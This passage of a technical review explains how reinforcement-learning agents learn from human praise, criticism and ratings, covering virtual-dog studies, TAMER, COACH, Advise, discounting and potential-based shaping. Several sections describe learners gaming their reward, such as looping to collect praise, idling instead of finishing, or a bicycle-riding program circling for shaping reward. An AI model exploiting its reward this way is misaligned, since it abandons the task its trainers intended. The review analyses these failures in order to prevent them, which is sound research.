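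Ho and colleagues found a similar partial fit with a virtual dog programmed to improve over several "days", whatever feedback it received. In a version with 41 people, praise for correct steps towards the goal fell steadily as the dog improved. After the dog had performed perfectly for seven days, the advantage of these steps was zero, but people still gave them about 0.4 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

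To judge an advantage, the rater also has to know how the learner usually behaves. People's estimates of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.93 with its true ability, where 1 is a perfect match. Their estimates of its daily improvement were much less accurate, with a correlation of 0.49.

The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites MacGlashan and colleagues as showing that feedback depends on the learner's policy, and concludes that an advantage represents feedback better than a reward does. The evidence that feedback depends on the policy is good, although the two experiments share some authors and both used virtual dogs. The advantage is a better approximation than a fixed reward, but people's grades differ from it in ways that could affect an algorithm.

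### What silence means

A rater who says nothing may be satisfied, disappointed or not paying attention. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) studied how people use silence. Their participants taught a virtual dog to run towards a rat that could appear at 12 places around the screen. After each run, they could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

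Loftin and colleagues sorted training sessions by whether the person responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the incorrect ones. In two studies with 105 volunteers, the sessions divided as follows:

| Strategy | Correct action | Incorrect action | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | Usually reward | Usually silence | 125 |
| Balanced | Usually reward | Usually punishment | 93 |
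| Punishment-focused | Usually silence | Usually punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Usually silence | Usually silence | 3 |

People who held back one kind of signal nearly always held back punishment, which again shows a preference for praise. But the researchers recruited some of the volunteers from dog-training communities, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad behaviour is a common method. In the first study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to teach this way. Among Mechanical Turk workers, who had no such connection, 85% of sessions with the dog were balanced and 14% were reward-focused.

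How much a learner can infer from silence depends on the trainer's strategy. Suppose a reward-focused trainer praises 90% of the actions they think are correct, criticises 10% of those they think are incorrect, and misjudges 8.5% of actions, the average that Loftin and colleagues estimated for their volunteers. Silence then follows 17% of correct actions and 83% of incorrect ones. It is about five times as likely after a mistake, so it is fairly strong evidence of one. Praise is stronger evidence, because it is about eleven times as likely after a correct action as after an incorrect one. If the trainer instead responded to 90% of both kinds of action, silence would follow 10% of each, and the learner could infer nothing from it.

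A learner can work out a trainer's strategy from situations in which it already knows the correct action. Loftin and colleagues built an algorithm that does this and interprets silence, and compared it with a similar one that ignores silence. In a study that 26 people completed, the first algorithm needed significantly fewer actions to learn the whole task. About three-quarters of the sessions began with a reward-focused strategy, so the benefit would probably be smaller with a more typical group of trainers.

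Most people kept to one strategy, with 85% of sessions in the first volunteer study showing the same strategy in both halves. The most common change, in 7% of sessions, was from reward-focused to balanced. Loftin and colleagues suggest that these trainers began to punish mistakes once the dog was mostly right, to protect what it had learned. If so, they stayed silent after mistakes less often as the session went on, and an algorithm that assumed a constant strategy would misinterpret their silence.

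The same experiments bear on the idea that people praise a machine because they feel for it. Loftin and colleagues replaced the dog with a robot, a snake or a plain arrow. Reward-focused sessions made up 14% of the total for the dog, 10% for the robot, 9% for the snake and 12% for the arrow. The differences between the dog and the robot, and between the snake and the arrow, were not significant. When the dog cried out at each punishment, the share rose to 24%. A rise would be expected if people felt for the dog, but the differences between these conditions were not significant either.

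### Payment or message?

A biscuit can be a reward, which leads a dog to repeat whatever it did to get it, or a message that the action was correct. Psychologists have often assumed that praise and punishment work in the first way, through ordinary reward learning, as Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) note in *Social is special*. The difference between a reward and a message matters when the learner can repeat a rewarded action without finishing the task, as with the robot arm that hovers beside the button.

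Ho, Cushman and colleagues later used such reward loops to test what teachers intend. Their virtual dog had to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. Teachers who think of treats as rewards for the dog to collect should avoid grades that give it a net gain for walking back and forth along the path, but those who think of treats as messages about its behaviour have no reason to worry about this.

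Of the 39 people who graded isolated steps, 36 gave grades that made at least one loop yield a net reward. To check that participants would also see a net reward in loops that mixed praise with punishment, the researchers asked whether a dog would prefer that mixture to no feedback. Changing the words on the scale made no difference. Another 80 people used either physical labels, such as "shock", "rub" and "biscuit", or verbal ones, such as "scold" and "strong praise", and about nine in ten in each group created a loop with a net reward.

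The participants meant different things by their grades. Fifteen people graded each step by whether it was correct. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, apparently to show that the path was allowed and the garden was not. A learner that took praise as a sign of the correct next step would misinterpret this second group.

The strongest evidence comes from three experiments in which the learner responded to feedback, with 180 people in each. Some participants taught algorithms that maximised reward, and others taught algorithms that inferred which behaviour the teacher wanted. In the first experiment, all the learners learned to stay on the path, but only those that inferred what the teacher wanted reliably entered the house. The others walked up and down collecting praise. In simulations, every type of algorithm could learn the task from a programmed teacher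 that rewarded only the final step and punished mistakes, so the task itself was not the obstacle. The other two experiments, one of which showed the learner as a child instead of a dog, had similar results.

Ho and colleagues found that people did not reduce their praise for correct steps on the path when a learner exploited that praise. In Knox and Stone's work, trainers gave mostly criticism to far-sighted learners. These findings can both be true because Knox and Stone compared all praise with all criticism, while Ho and colleagues looked only at grades for correct steps. For example, people may punish a dog for turning back and still praise it each time it comes forward again.

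Long experience with a successful learner does weaken the loops. Ho and colleagues calculated the total grade for one six-step loop through the path and garden. It averaged 1.20 for isolated steps and 0.19, not significantly different from zero, after the dog had performed perfectly for seven days. By then the dog had already learned the task, so the change would have come too late for a learner stuck in the loop.

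People also seem to understand punishment between humans as a message. Mott and Solomon (2025) asked participants to predict how someone would behave after a punishment directed at either the person or their action. When the recipient mistook one kind of punishment for the other, participants' predictions matched the kind the recipient believed they had received.

### Four readings of "+1"

An algorithm could treat a "+1" as a reward for the current step, as the value of everything that follows (the TAMER algorithm), as a measure of how much better an action was than the learner's usual behaviour (COACH), or as information about which action is correct. This choice can determine what the learner learns to do.

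Suppose a dog can take three routes home: through a flowerbed, by a detour around it, or along a direct path. Its owner likes the direct path best and the flowerbed least. The dog usually tramples the flowerbed. One day it takes the detour, and the owner gives it a +1. Weeks later, when the detour has become a habit, the dog tries the direct path and gets another +1.

| Reading | Lesson from the first +1 | Lesson from the second +1 |
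|---|---|---|
| Reward for this step | Return to the fork and choose the detour again, to collect more | The direct path also pays, so keep returning to the fork |
| Value of all that follows | The detour is worth 1 | Both routes are worth 1, so either will do |
| Advantage over usual behaviour | The detour is better than the flowerbed | The direct path is better than the detour, so switch |
| Message about the correct action | The detour is correct, so the direct path is probably wrong | One of the two signals was a mistake |

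Under the first reading, the dog stays outside because the repeated rewards are worth more than going home. If it takes four moves to return to the fork and choose again, and γ is 0.9, those rewards are worth 1 + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁸ + …, or about 2.9, while going home is worth 1. With γ = 0, the dog would ignore the later rewards, and the first reading would give the same result as the second.

Only the advantage reading leads the dog to prefer the direct path, because this owner praises improvement. If the owner instead gave +1 for any route that avoids the flowerbed, the same learner would treat each +1 as a reason to repeat what it had just done, and could get stuck with whichever route it happened to take more often.

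The readings also differ on what a stronger signal means. If feedback is a reward, a value or an advantage, "great!" marks a better action than "good", but if it is a message about which action is correct, "great!" may only mean that the rater is more certain. Loftin and colleagues suggest this, and add that a strong signal may come from frustration or from the rater's view of the learner's overall performance. Their experiments allowed only one strength of reward and one of punishment, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

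Ho and colleagues' dog-training scale provides some evidence that people's grades do not add up like numbers. They told participants that positive and negative values were balanced, with a shock at −1, a scolding at −0.5, praise at 0.5 and treats at 1. Two scoldings followed by two rounds of praise therefore add up to zero, but 25 of the 39 participants thought a dog would prefer them to nothing. Only 16 thought a dog would prefer a shock followed by two rounds of praise to nothing, although that also adds up to zero. Participants also used the continuous slider much like a set of buttons, placing 79% of grades on or very near one of its five labelled points.

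### When reasonable teachers disagree

People who want a machine to learn the same thing may still grade it differently. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set. In this card game, the player looks for three cards whose number, shape, colour and fill are each either the same on all three cards or different on all three. Each board had only one correct answer.

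Nearly everyone gave correct answers full marks, with an average of 9.87, but people differed in how they gave partial credit for wrong answers. Nine people's scores depended on how many of the chosen cards belonged to the correct answer, seven people's on how many features obeyed the rule, and the other 20 people's on both. A simple formula based on these two counts explained an average of 84% of the variation in a person's scores.

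Georgiou and colleagues then used each person's formula to score 10 million simulated boards and trained a separate neural network on each set of scores. On new boards, the worst network found the correct answer 3.2% of the time and the best one 100%. The formulas were consistent, so careless scoring cannot explain the gap. A likely reason is that some kinds of partial credit are easier for a network to learn. Checking whether a feature obeys the rule requires only the three chosen cards, but counting how many of those cards belong to the correct answer requires finding that answer first. People who knew more about machine learning, or who had played Set before, did not produce significantly better networks.

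One remedy is to ask for a number whose meaning is clear from the start. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) had people report what percentage of a task a robot had completed. In studies with 76 people online and 40 in a public place, these reports reflected how far the robot had got and showed which actions were harmless but useless. Yu and colleagues also found that the reports were likely to be more consistent between people than other feedback, without taking extra time or effort. Progress reports could also prevent loops if the algorithm rewards changes in progress, because with no discounting, a dog that walks back along the path loses exactly what it gained by walking forward.

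## How can live praise and criticism train an agent?

An algorithm that learns from live praise and criticism has to work out which recent action each signal was about and how the signal should change the machine's behaviour. Among well-known methods, TAMER treats a signal as a value, COACH treats it as an advantage, and policy shaping treats it as a message about the correct action. None of them adds up signals over time like ordinary reward, because learners that do so tend to repeat loops of actions that earn praise.

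### TAMER predicts the trainer's signal

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, proposed "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", a method in which the learner builds a model of its trainer. The model is a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the signal the trainer would give for action a in state s. The learner repeats three steps:

1. It reads any signal h that the trainer has just given and calculates the error, h − Ĥ(s, a).
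2. It adjusts the model to make that error smaller. If there was no signal it changes nothing, since the trainer may have looked away.
3. It predicts the signal for every action available in the new state and takes the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose the robot arm starts with a prediction of 0 for both directions and moves left, away from the button. The trainer presses −1, and an algorithm that corrects a fifth of each error lowers the prediction for left to −0.2. The prediction for right is still 0, so the arm moves right next. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, found that such criticism produced enough exploration in their tasks without any random moves. Criticism would not be enough if the trainer didn't know a better action existed.

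TAMER chooses actions using only the next signal it predicts, which amounts to setting γ = 0. It can ignore later signals because the trainer has already considered where each action leads. A person who sees the arm turn towards the button can praise the movement at once, whereas a programmed reward might arrive only when the arm presses the button. Learning from such a trainer becomes ordinary regression, with the signals as labels.

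The method uses the size of a signal as well as its sign. In most of these experiments the trainer had one key for praise and one for criticism, and pressing faster made the signal stronger. Once training ends, the learner always takes the action with the highest prediction, and the sizes of past signals help determine which action that is. If an action receives +1 three times and −5 once, its average is −0.5. The learner would drop it in favour of an action that averages zero, whereas a learner that only counted signs would keep it.

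### A late key press

People take time to react, so a fast agent may have taken several actions by the time the trainer presses a key. TAMER assumes a probability distribution over reaction delays and uses it to divide credit among recent time steps. Each step's share equals the probability that the trainer was responding to it.

In one of Knox and Stone's test tasks, a simulated car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a key press arrives just as a time step ends, the shares are as follows:

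| Time before the key press | Share of the credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds | 0.375 |

The most recent step gets no credit because nobody reacts that quickly. The step before it gets a smaller share than the others because only part of it lies within the window. The algorithm then averages its predictions, weighted by these shares, and compares the result with the signal. If every prediction was 0 and the trainer pressed +1, the error is 1, and the algorithm raises the predictions for the three eligible steps in proportion to their shares. At least two of those steps probably had nothing to do with the praise. Over many key presses, though, the action that earned the praise appears repeatedly in the window, while the steps around it vary.

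This isn't necessary in slower tasks. The Tetris program in the same experiments placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could respond to each placement before the next.

### What TAMER could learn

Live feedback improved the Tetris program quickly, but only to a low level of play. Nine people trained it, and by the third game it cleared an average of 66 lines. A program that learned from the game's own score needed about 120 games to reach 50. The best programs of the time eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games and showed no learning in the first hundred. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the program further.

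Nineteen people trained the car, which had to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Agents trained by the best five people consistently beat two carefully tuned standard algorithms, while those trained by the worst five ended up somewhat behind one of the algorithms. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

These learners used simple models that added up features chosen by a programmer. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the simple model with a neural network that learned from screen images of the Atari game Bowling. Each pair of images contained 51,200 numbers, far too many for a network to learn to interpret from a few minutes of feedback. So before any person took part, the researchers trained part of the network to compress each pair into 100 numbers and reconstruct the images from them. Human feedback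 then only had to train the rest of the network. The program also stored every feedback signal and kept learning from old ones between new key presses.

Nine people each trained the program for 15 minutes, giving roughly 1,000 signals. On average, it overtook its trainers' own scores after seven minutes, and six of the nine ended with a program that played better than they did. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning had scored between 35 and 70 points out of 270 in Bowling even after days of training. The original TAMER, given the same images, failed to learn a useful policy. Bowling probably suits the method well because a good throw is easier to recognize than to make. Warnell and colleagues tested no other game.

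The assumption about delay mattered here too, because trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, two to four seconds after the decisive action. Giving equal credit to all actions in a window reaching back four seconds therefore worked better than concentrating credit on the last second before the feedback. At 20 actions per second, the longer window covers about 76 actions. The right delay depends on what the trainer is waiting to see, so a designer has to find it for each task.

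### COACH moves the policy directly

COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, keeps no model of the trainer. MacGlashan and colleagues designed it after their experiments with virtual dogs suggested that people's feedback resembles an advantage. It stores only a policy, as a set of adjustable numbers θ that determine the probability π(a|s) of each action, and changes them after every signal:

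change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here f is the trainer's signal and α is a small step size. The last term is the gradient of the log-probability, which gives the direction to move θ to make the chosen action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction and criticism moves it the opposite way, by an amount proportional to the size of the signal.

Suppose the robot arm has one adjustable number for each direction, and the odds of moving right rather than left are exp(θ_right − θ_left). The arm currently moves right 25% of the time, and the learning rate α is 0.5. If it moves right and the trainer gives +1, the update raises θ_right by 0.375 and lowers θ_left by the same amount, so the chance of moving right rises to 41%. A +4 would instead raise it to 87%, and a −1 would lower it to 14%.

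The logarithm helps when a trainer praises almost everything. If the trainer gives +1 for both directions, each move to the right raises θ_right by 0.375 and each move to the left lowers it by 0.125. But the arm moves left three times as often, so the changes cancel out on average. COACH therefore learns from differences between the signals for different actions in the same state, and constant praise does no lasting harm on average. It does add noise, because a chance run of moves in one direction can still shift the policy.

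MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve, provided that the signals equal the advantage on average. People's grades meet that condition only partly, so convergence isn't guaranteed in practice. Raw scores from 0 to 10 would also cause problems, because even a 2 would count as praise. Subtracting the trainer's usual score first would work better.

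To allow for late key presses, COACH assumes a fixed delay and keeps a fading record of earlier actions, called an eligibility trace. At each step the algorithm multiplies the trace by a number λ just below 1 and adds the newest gradient, so a signal also affects earlier actions, but less strongly the older they are. MacGlashan and colleagues used this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a games controller with buttons for +1, −1 and +4. For the +1 and −1 buttons λ was 0.95, which halves an action's weight about every half second. For the +4 button it was 0.9999, so halving took almost four minutes. A +4 was therefore larger than a +1 and also reached much further back, reinforcing most of what the robot had done during the session.

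The robot learned five behaviours, including following a pink ball and backing away from it, in less than two minutes each. For one of them, the trainer used a technique from animal training: she or he first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and pressed +4 when it arrived. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

TAMER learned three of the five behaviours on the same robot and kept forgetting what it had learned earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues set up a test that shows why. They praised the robot repeatedly in quick succession for staying still near the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still, and they gave it a single unit of praise. It then drove forward. If TAMER predicts 5 for staying and 3 for driving, a +1 for staying is 4 points below the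 prediction, and the correction can push the prediction for staying below 3. Under COACH, any praise makes the praised action more likely.

This is a weakness of TAMER whenever trainers praise less as the learner improves. The comparison as a whole is less conclusive, because one of the researchers did the training, knew how both algorithms worked and used strategies that COACH was designed to exploit.

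### Policy shaping counts votes

A trainer's signal may also be a plain statement that an action was right or wrong. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, built an algorithm called Advise on this reading. It assumes that the trainer knows the right action but that some signals are mistaken, and calls the share of correct signals the consistency, C. For each action in each state it keeps d, the number of "right" signals minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is right is then:

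C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If an action is right, each "right" signal has probability C and each "wrong" one has probability 1 − C. If the action is wrong, these probabilities are swapped. Each "right" signal therefore multiplies the odds that the action is right by C / (1 − C), and each "wrong" one divides them by the same number. The signals' combined effect depends only on d, the surplus of "right" signals over "wrong" ones, so three approvals and no criticisms count the same as ten approvals and seven criticisms.

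With C = 0.8, each approval multiplies the odds by 4. Starting from even odds, a surplus of one approval gives a probability of 0.8, a surplus of two gives 0.941, and a surplus of three gives 0.985. For a careless trainer with C = 0.55, a surplus of three gives only 0.646, and reaching 0.985 takes a surplus of 21.

Advise also combines the trainer's opinion with what the learner has found out from the task's own reward, by calculating a probability for each action from each source and multiplying them. Suppose the trainer's signals favour right over left by 0.8 to 0.2, while the arm's own experience favours left by 0.7 to 0.3. The products are 0.24 for right and 0.14 for left, so the arm moves right 63% of the time. As experience accumulates, the learner's own probabilities move closer to 0 or 1 and can outweigh a few signals from the trainer.

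Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program in place of the trainer. When the program commented correctly on every action, Advise did much better than a learner that turned each comment into extra reward. With feedback on half the actions and a consistency of 0.8, Advise was still ahead in Frogger but slightly behind in Pac-Man. These tests left out much of what makes real trainers difficult, since feedback was never delayed, the program never changed its standards, and Advise knew the program's true consistency. In separate tests, greatly underestimating the consistency made Advise almost ignore the feedback. Overestimating it sped up learning in both games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that this can lead to a worse final policy when feedback is rare.

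Of the three methods, TAMER and COACH can use the size of a signal, while Advise uses only its sign. They also treat a trainer's change of mind differently:

| | TAMER | COACH | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does "great" count for more than "good"? | Yes, it raises the prediction further | Yes, it moves the policy further | No |
| Weak praise for an action that earned strong praise before | Can make the action less likely | Makes it more likely | Makes it more likely |
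| Early praise, then equal criticism | The recent signals count for most | Each signal moves the policy from where it now stands | The signals cancel out |

Giving stronger signals a higher consistency would be an easy way to add grades to Advise. If strong signals were correct 95% of the time, each would multiply the odds by 19 and count for about as much as two ordinary ones. But this would treat strength as certainty, so a trainer who is sure of a trivial point would outweigh one who is unsure of an important one.

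### Why far-sighted learners fail on generous trainers

Far-sighted learning is standard when a programmer writes the reward, but with human reward it can teach a machine to put off finishing. Suppose a trainer gives the robot arm a 3 for each harmless idle step and an 8 for each step of a quick, correct attempt. Finishing in three steps earns a total of 24, while idling for twenty steps earns 60. A learner that maximises the undiscounted total will idle, even though the trainer scored each step of the finishing attempt higher. With discounting, finishing has the higher return only if the discount factor γ is below about 0.86.

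More idling makes the problem worse. With a discount factor of γ = 1, any loop with a net positive reward has infinite value, so no finite reward for finishing can outweigh it. Even with γ = 0.99, a loop that averages a reward of 0.5 per step has a value of about 50.

Knox and Stone tested this with reward models fitted to the feedback of the 19 people who had trained the car. They gave each model to a standard learning algorithm and varied γ. With γ = 1, all 19 learners failed to reach the top of the hill by the end of training, the worst possible result. With γ = 0.99, 18 failed. As performance fell, predicted human reward rose, so the algorithm was succeeding at its assigned objective. However, the 19 people had taught a short-sighted learner and might have graded a far-sighted one differently.

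The maze experiment, in which people taught a simulated robot to find water, removed this doubt because each person trained the learner they were grading. Success still fell steadily as γ increased. For 35 of the 42 trainers, the final reward model contained at least one loop with a net gain. This was also true for half of the trainers who had mostly criticised the robot, so stricter training does not reliably prevent such loops.

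The simplest remedy is to have the agent consider only immediate reward (γ = 0), as TAMER does. Earlier researchers had mostly moved in this direction without explaining why, usually setting γ between 0.7 and 0.9 for human reward, while values below 0.9 are rare for programmed reward. The drawback of γ = 0 is that the trainer has to supervise every step, because the agent learns what to do in each situation but not the goal of the task.

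Knox and Stone's other remedy keeps the learner far-sighted but hides the end of the task from it. When the robot reaches the water, it goes back to the start, and the algorithm treats this as one more step in an endless task, so finishing no longer cuts off praise. In the example with the arm, finishing and starting again earns 8 per step indefinitely, while idling earns 3. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best policy in an endless task, so a generally friendly trainer does no harm.

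This worked in a repeat of the maze experiment with 107 people. Robots did about equally well at every γ below 1, but those with γ = 0.99 learned where the goal was as well as how to get there, which the short-sighted ones did not. Knox and Stone placed each of the 19 successfully trained robots from the γ = 0.99 group in ten cells off its usual route, and 18 of them found the water from every cell. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, nine of the 19 found another way, while no robot with γ below 0.9 did.

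The success depended on the maze having only 30 cells, few enough for the algorithm to recalculate every cell's value about 40 times per step. In larger tasks, an algorithm has to concentrate on situations near the current one. When Knox and Stone imposed this restriction, the robot took an average of 272 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 without it. They suspect that generous feedback was again the cause. Places the robot had visited had positive values, while unvisited places were still at their initial value of zero, so the robot tended to stay where it had already been praised.

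They also considered making every reward negative, which would push the robot to finish quickly. But such a robot hurries towards anything that ends the attempt. In a maze with a pit near the start, the best way to avoid further punishment may be to fall in. They advised using short-sighted learning in practical applications and treating the far-sighted kind as a research problem.

### Adding approval to a task's own reward

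Some tasks have a built-in reward, such as one point for pressing a button. A learner that moves at random may take a long time to earn that point, and approval along the way could help it learn faster. Adding extra reward to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong. In a case from 1998, a program learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop that earned this reward over and over.

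A particular form of extra reward avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. A move from state s to state s′ then earns:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The learner thus gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses it when it moves back. Over an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted total of these rewards is:

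[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If the designer sets the potential of final states to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the learner started. The value of every action in a state therefore falls by the same amount, so each action's advantage is unchanged and the best action stays the best.

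Suppose a position near the button has a potential of 3 and a position touching it has a potential of 6. Without discounting, moving in gives a reward of 3 and moving back gives −3, so the total is zero. With γ = 0.9, moving in gives 2.4 and moving back one step later gives −3.3, for a discounted total of −0.57. Staying near the button for two steps also gives −0.57, so the learner has no reason to prefer moving in and back to staying still.

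Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this form always preserves the best policy, and that no other form always does if the designer doesn't know how the environment responds to actions. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a simple version of the condition for undiscounted reward, that the extra rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero.

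Raw praise does not meet this condition. To meet it, a trainer would have to take back exactly as much reward when the arm retreats as they gave when it advanced, on every possible route. Few of the people who graded virtual dogs for Ho and colleagues did this. The derivation also needs a number that depends only on the state, whereas trainers' grades depend on how the learner usually behaves. The progress reports that Yu and colleagues collected fit better, because "60% complete" describes a state and could serve as its potential.

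Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, tried to convert praise for actions into potentials automatically. Their algorithm learns a second set of values, with the sign-reversed praise as the reward, and uses them as the potential of each action in each state. The resulting extra reward equals the original praise on average. They tested it on a grid where a program praised every move right or down, towards the goal. A learner that received this praise as plain extra reward got worse over time, because it could earn praise by stepping right and then left without getting closer to the goal. With the conversion, the learner reached the goal and learned faster than one that received no praise.

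The result is encouraging, but the guarantee behind it is doubtful. If the extra reward equals the praise on average, a loop of actions that earns net praise should also earn net extra reward on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that the best policy stays the best because the potentials all start at zero. But by the time the learner makes later choices, the potentials have changed and differ between actions in the same state, so they don't fully cancel, and the remainder depends on the action chosen. Their experiment gave each learner 100 attempts, so it shows faster early learning but not what happens in the long run.

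A correct potential changes only how quickly the machine learns. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several common algorithms, adding a potential produces the same updates as using the potentials as the learner's initial value estimates. Approval in this form is therefore an initial estimate that the learner can revise with experience. That is desirable if the task's own reward describes what people want. If the reward leaves something out, such as not scratching the table on the way to the button, a potential cannot add it, because potentials are designed to leave the best policy unchanged.

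Approval can also influence the learner's choices without changing its reward. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) tried eight ways of combining TAMER feedback with a task's own reward. According to Griffith and colleagues, two of them consistently did best. One adds the predicted approval to an action's estimated value only when the learner chooses what to do. The other sometimes has the learner take the action with the most predicted approval. In both, the trainer's influence fades over time, leaving a policy based on the task's reward, but it is difficult to choose how fast it should fade. When Griffith and colleagues moved to a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states and kept the old settings, both strategies had almost no effect, while Advise still helped.

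### Live feedback after 2017

The main alternative to TAMER (2008), policy shaping (2013), COACH (2017) and Deep TAMER (2017) was demonstration, in which a person takes the controls and shows the machine what to do. In *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Knox, Taylor and Stone compared feedback with demonstration in a pilot study of 16 students, who taught a program to balance a pole and drive a car up a hill. Demonstration gave better results in both tasks. However, the gap almost disappeared when students who used feedback second were compared with students who used demonstration second, which suggests that giving feedback takes more practice. Most of the students gave feedback first, and the researchers did no significance tests. The case for feedback is clearer where demonstration is impractical, for example with a robot that has too many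 joints for a person to steer.

By 2025, researchers were still collecting live scores for robots, but a person no longer had to supply every score the learner used. In Georgiou and colleagues' card-game experiment, formulas fitted to people's scores did most of the grading. A person grading one board per second would have needed 116 days without a break to grade as many boards as one formula did. This method keeps TAMER's central idea of predicting the trainer's scores, but the trainer no longer sees what the network is learning and cannot correct it during training.

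COACH treats feedback as a comparison between an action and the learner's current policy. The 2026 review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* also favors this interpretation, which suits a trainer who stays and adjusts to the learner. Stored scores are harder to interpret this way because the learner's policy may have changed since they were given.

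## How does a rating of a whole performance become a reward for each step?

A rater usually judges a whole recording at once, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward for every step. A two-second clip of a running robot can contain 50 steps, and the rater may say only that it was "average". The usual solution, as with comparisons of clips, is a reward model that assigns each step a reward so that the total explains the rating. Many sets of step rewards have the same total, so a single rating provides very little information about the reward for each step.

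More clips narrow the choice, because the reward model has to give the same movement the same reward wherever it occurs. Suppose the robot arm can approach the button, bump the table or press the button, and a rater scores three clips from 0 to 10:

| Clip | Rating |
|---|---|
| Approach, bump, press | 5 |
| Approach, approach, press | 10 |
| Approach, approach, bump | 1 |

If each rating equals the sum of the step rewards, the only rewards that fit are 2 for an approach, −3 for a bump and 6 for a press. The rater never scored a bump by itself, but replacing an approach with a bump lowered the clip's rating by 5 points. This method works only if movements occur in different combinations. If the arm bumped the table every time it pressed the button, the ratings would determine only the total reward for the two together, and the arm could not learn that the bump was unwelcome.

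Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, fit ratings from 1 to 10 in this way, by minimising the average of:

(rating − sum of predicted step rewards)²

This treats the ratings as cardinal. If only their order is reliable, we know that a press is better than an approach and an approach is better than a bump, but not by how much. Rewards of 1 for an approach, 0 for a bump and 6 for a press would rank the clips in the same order as the original 2, −3 and 6. Under the original rewards, two approaches total 4 and a bump followed by a press totals 3. Under the alternative, the totals are 2 and 6, so the arm might learn to hit the table on its way to the button.

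### Ratings as classes

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a rating as a class instead of a number. Their algorithm adds up the predicted step rewards in each clip, then rescales the totals so that the lowest in the data is 0 and the highest is 1. Boundaries B₀ = 0, B₁, …, Bₙ = 1 divide this range into one interval for each of the n levels. If R is a clip's rescaled total, the predicted probability that the rater chooses level i is:

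Q(i) = exp(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)) / (the sum of the same expression over all levels)

The product in the exponent is negative only when R is between the two boundaries, so the level whose interval contains R gets the highest probability. The number k represents how reliable the ratings are, and *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a higher k as higher confidence. The loss is the sum of −ln Q over all clips, where Q is the predicted probability of the level the rater chose.

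Suppose there are three levels with boundaries at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the predicted total for a clip is 0.4, and k is 10:

| Level | Interval | Exponent | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 to 1/3 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| Average | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Good | 2/3 to 1 | −1.60 | 0.09 |

If the rater called the clip "average", the loss is −ln 0.55, or about 0.59. If the rater called it "good", the loss is about 2.37, and the algorithm raises the predicted rewards for the steps in that clip. With k = 100, the same total would make "average" 99% likely, and a rating of "good" would produce a much larger loss.

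The algorithm sets the boundaries so that each interval contains as many clips as the rater assigned to that level. If a rater called two of ten clips bad, five average and three good, one boundary is halfway between the second- and third-lowest predicted totals, and the other is halfway between the seventh and eighth. The method can therefore adapt to strict and lenient raters.

In this example, "average" is most likely when the predicted total is in the middle of its interval, but "bad" and "good" are most likely at the ends of the scale. White and colleagues state that every level is most likely in the middle of its interval. The squared terms in their formula cancel out, and the remaining terms make "bad" most likely at a total of 0, where its probability is 0.90, compared with 0.75 in the middle of its interval. The loss therefore pushes the predicted totals of bad clips towards the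 bottom, those of good clips towards the top and those of average clips towards the centre. This tends to reduce differences within each level, although a rater may have used "average" both for a clip that was barely acceptable and for one that was nearly good.

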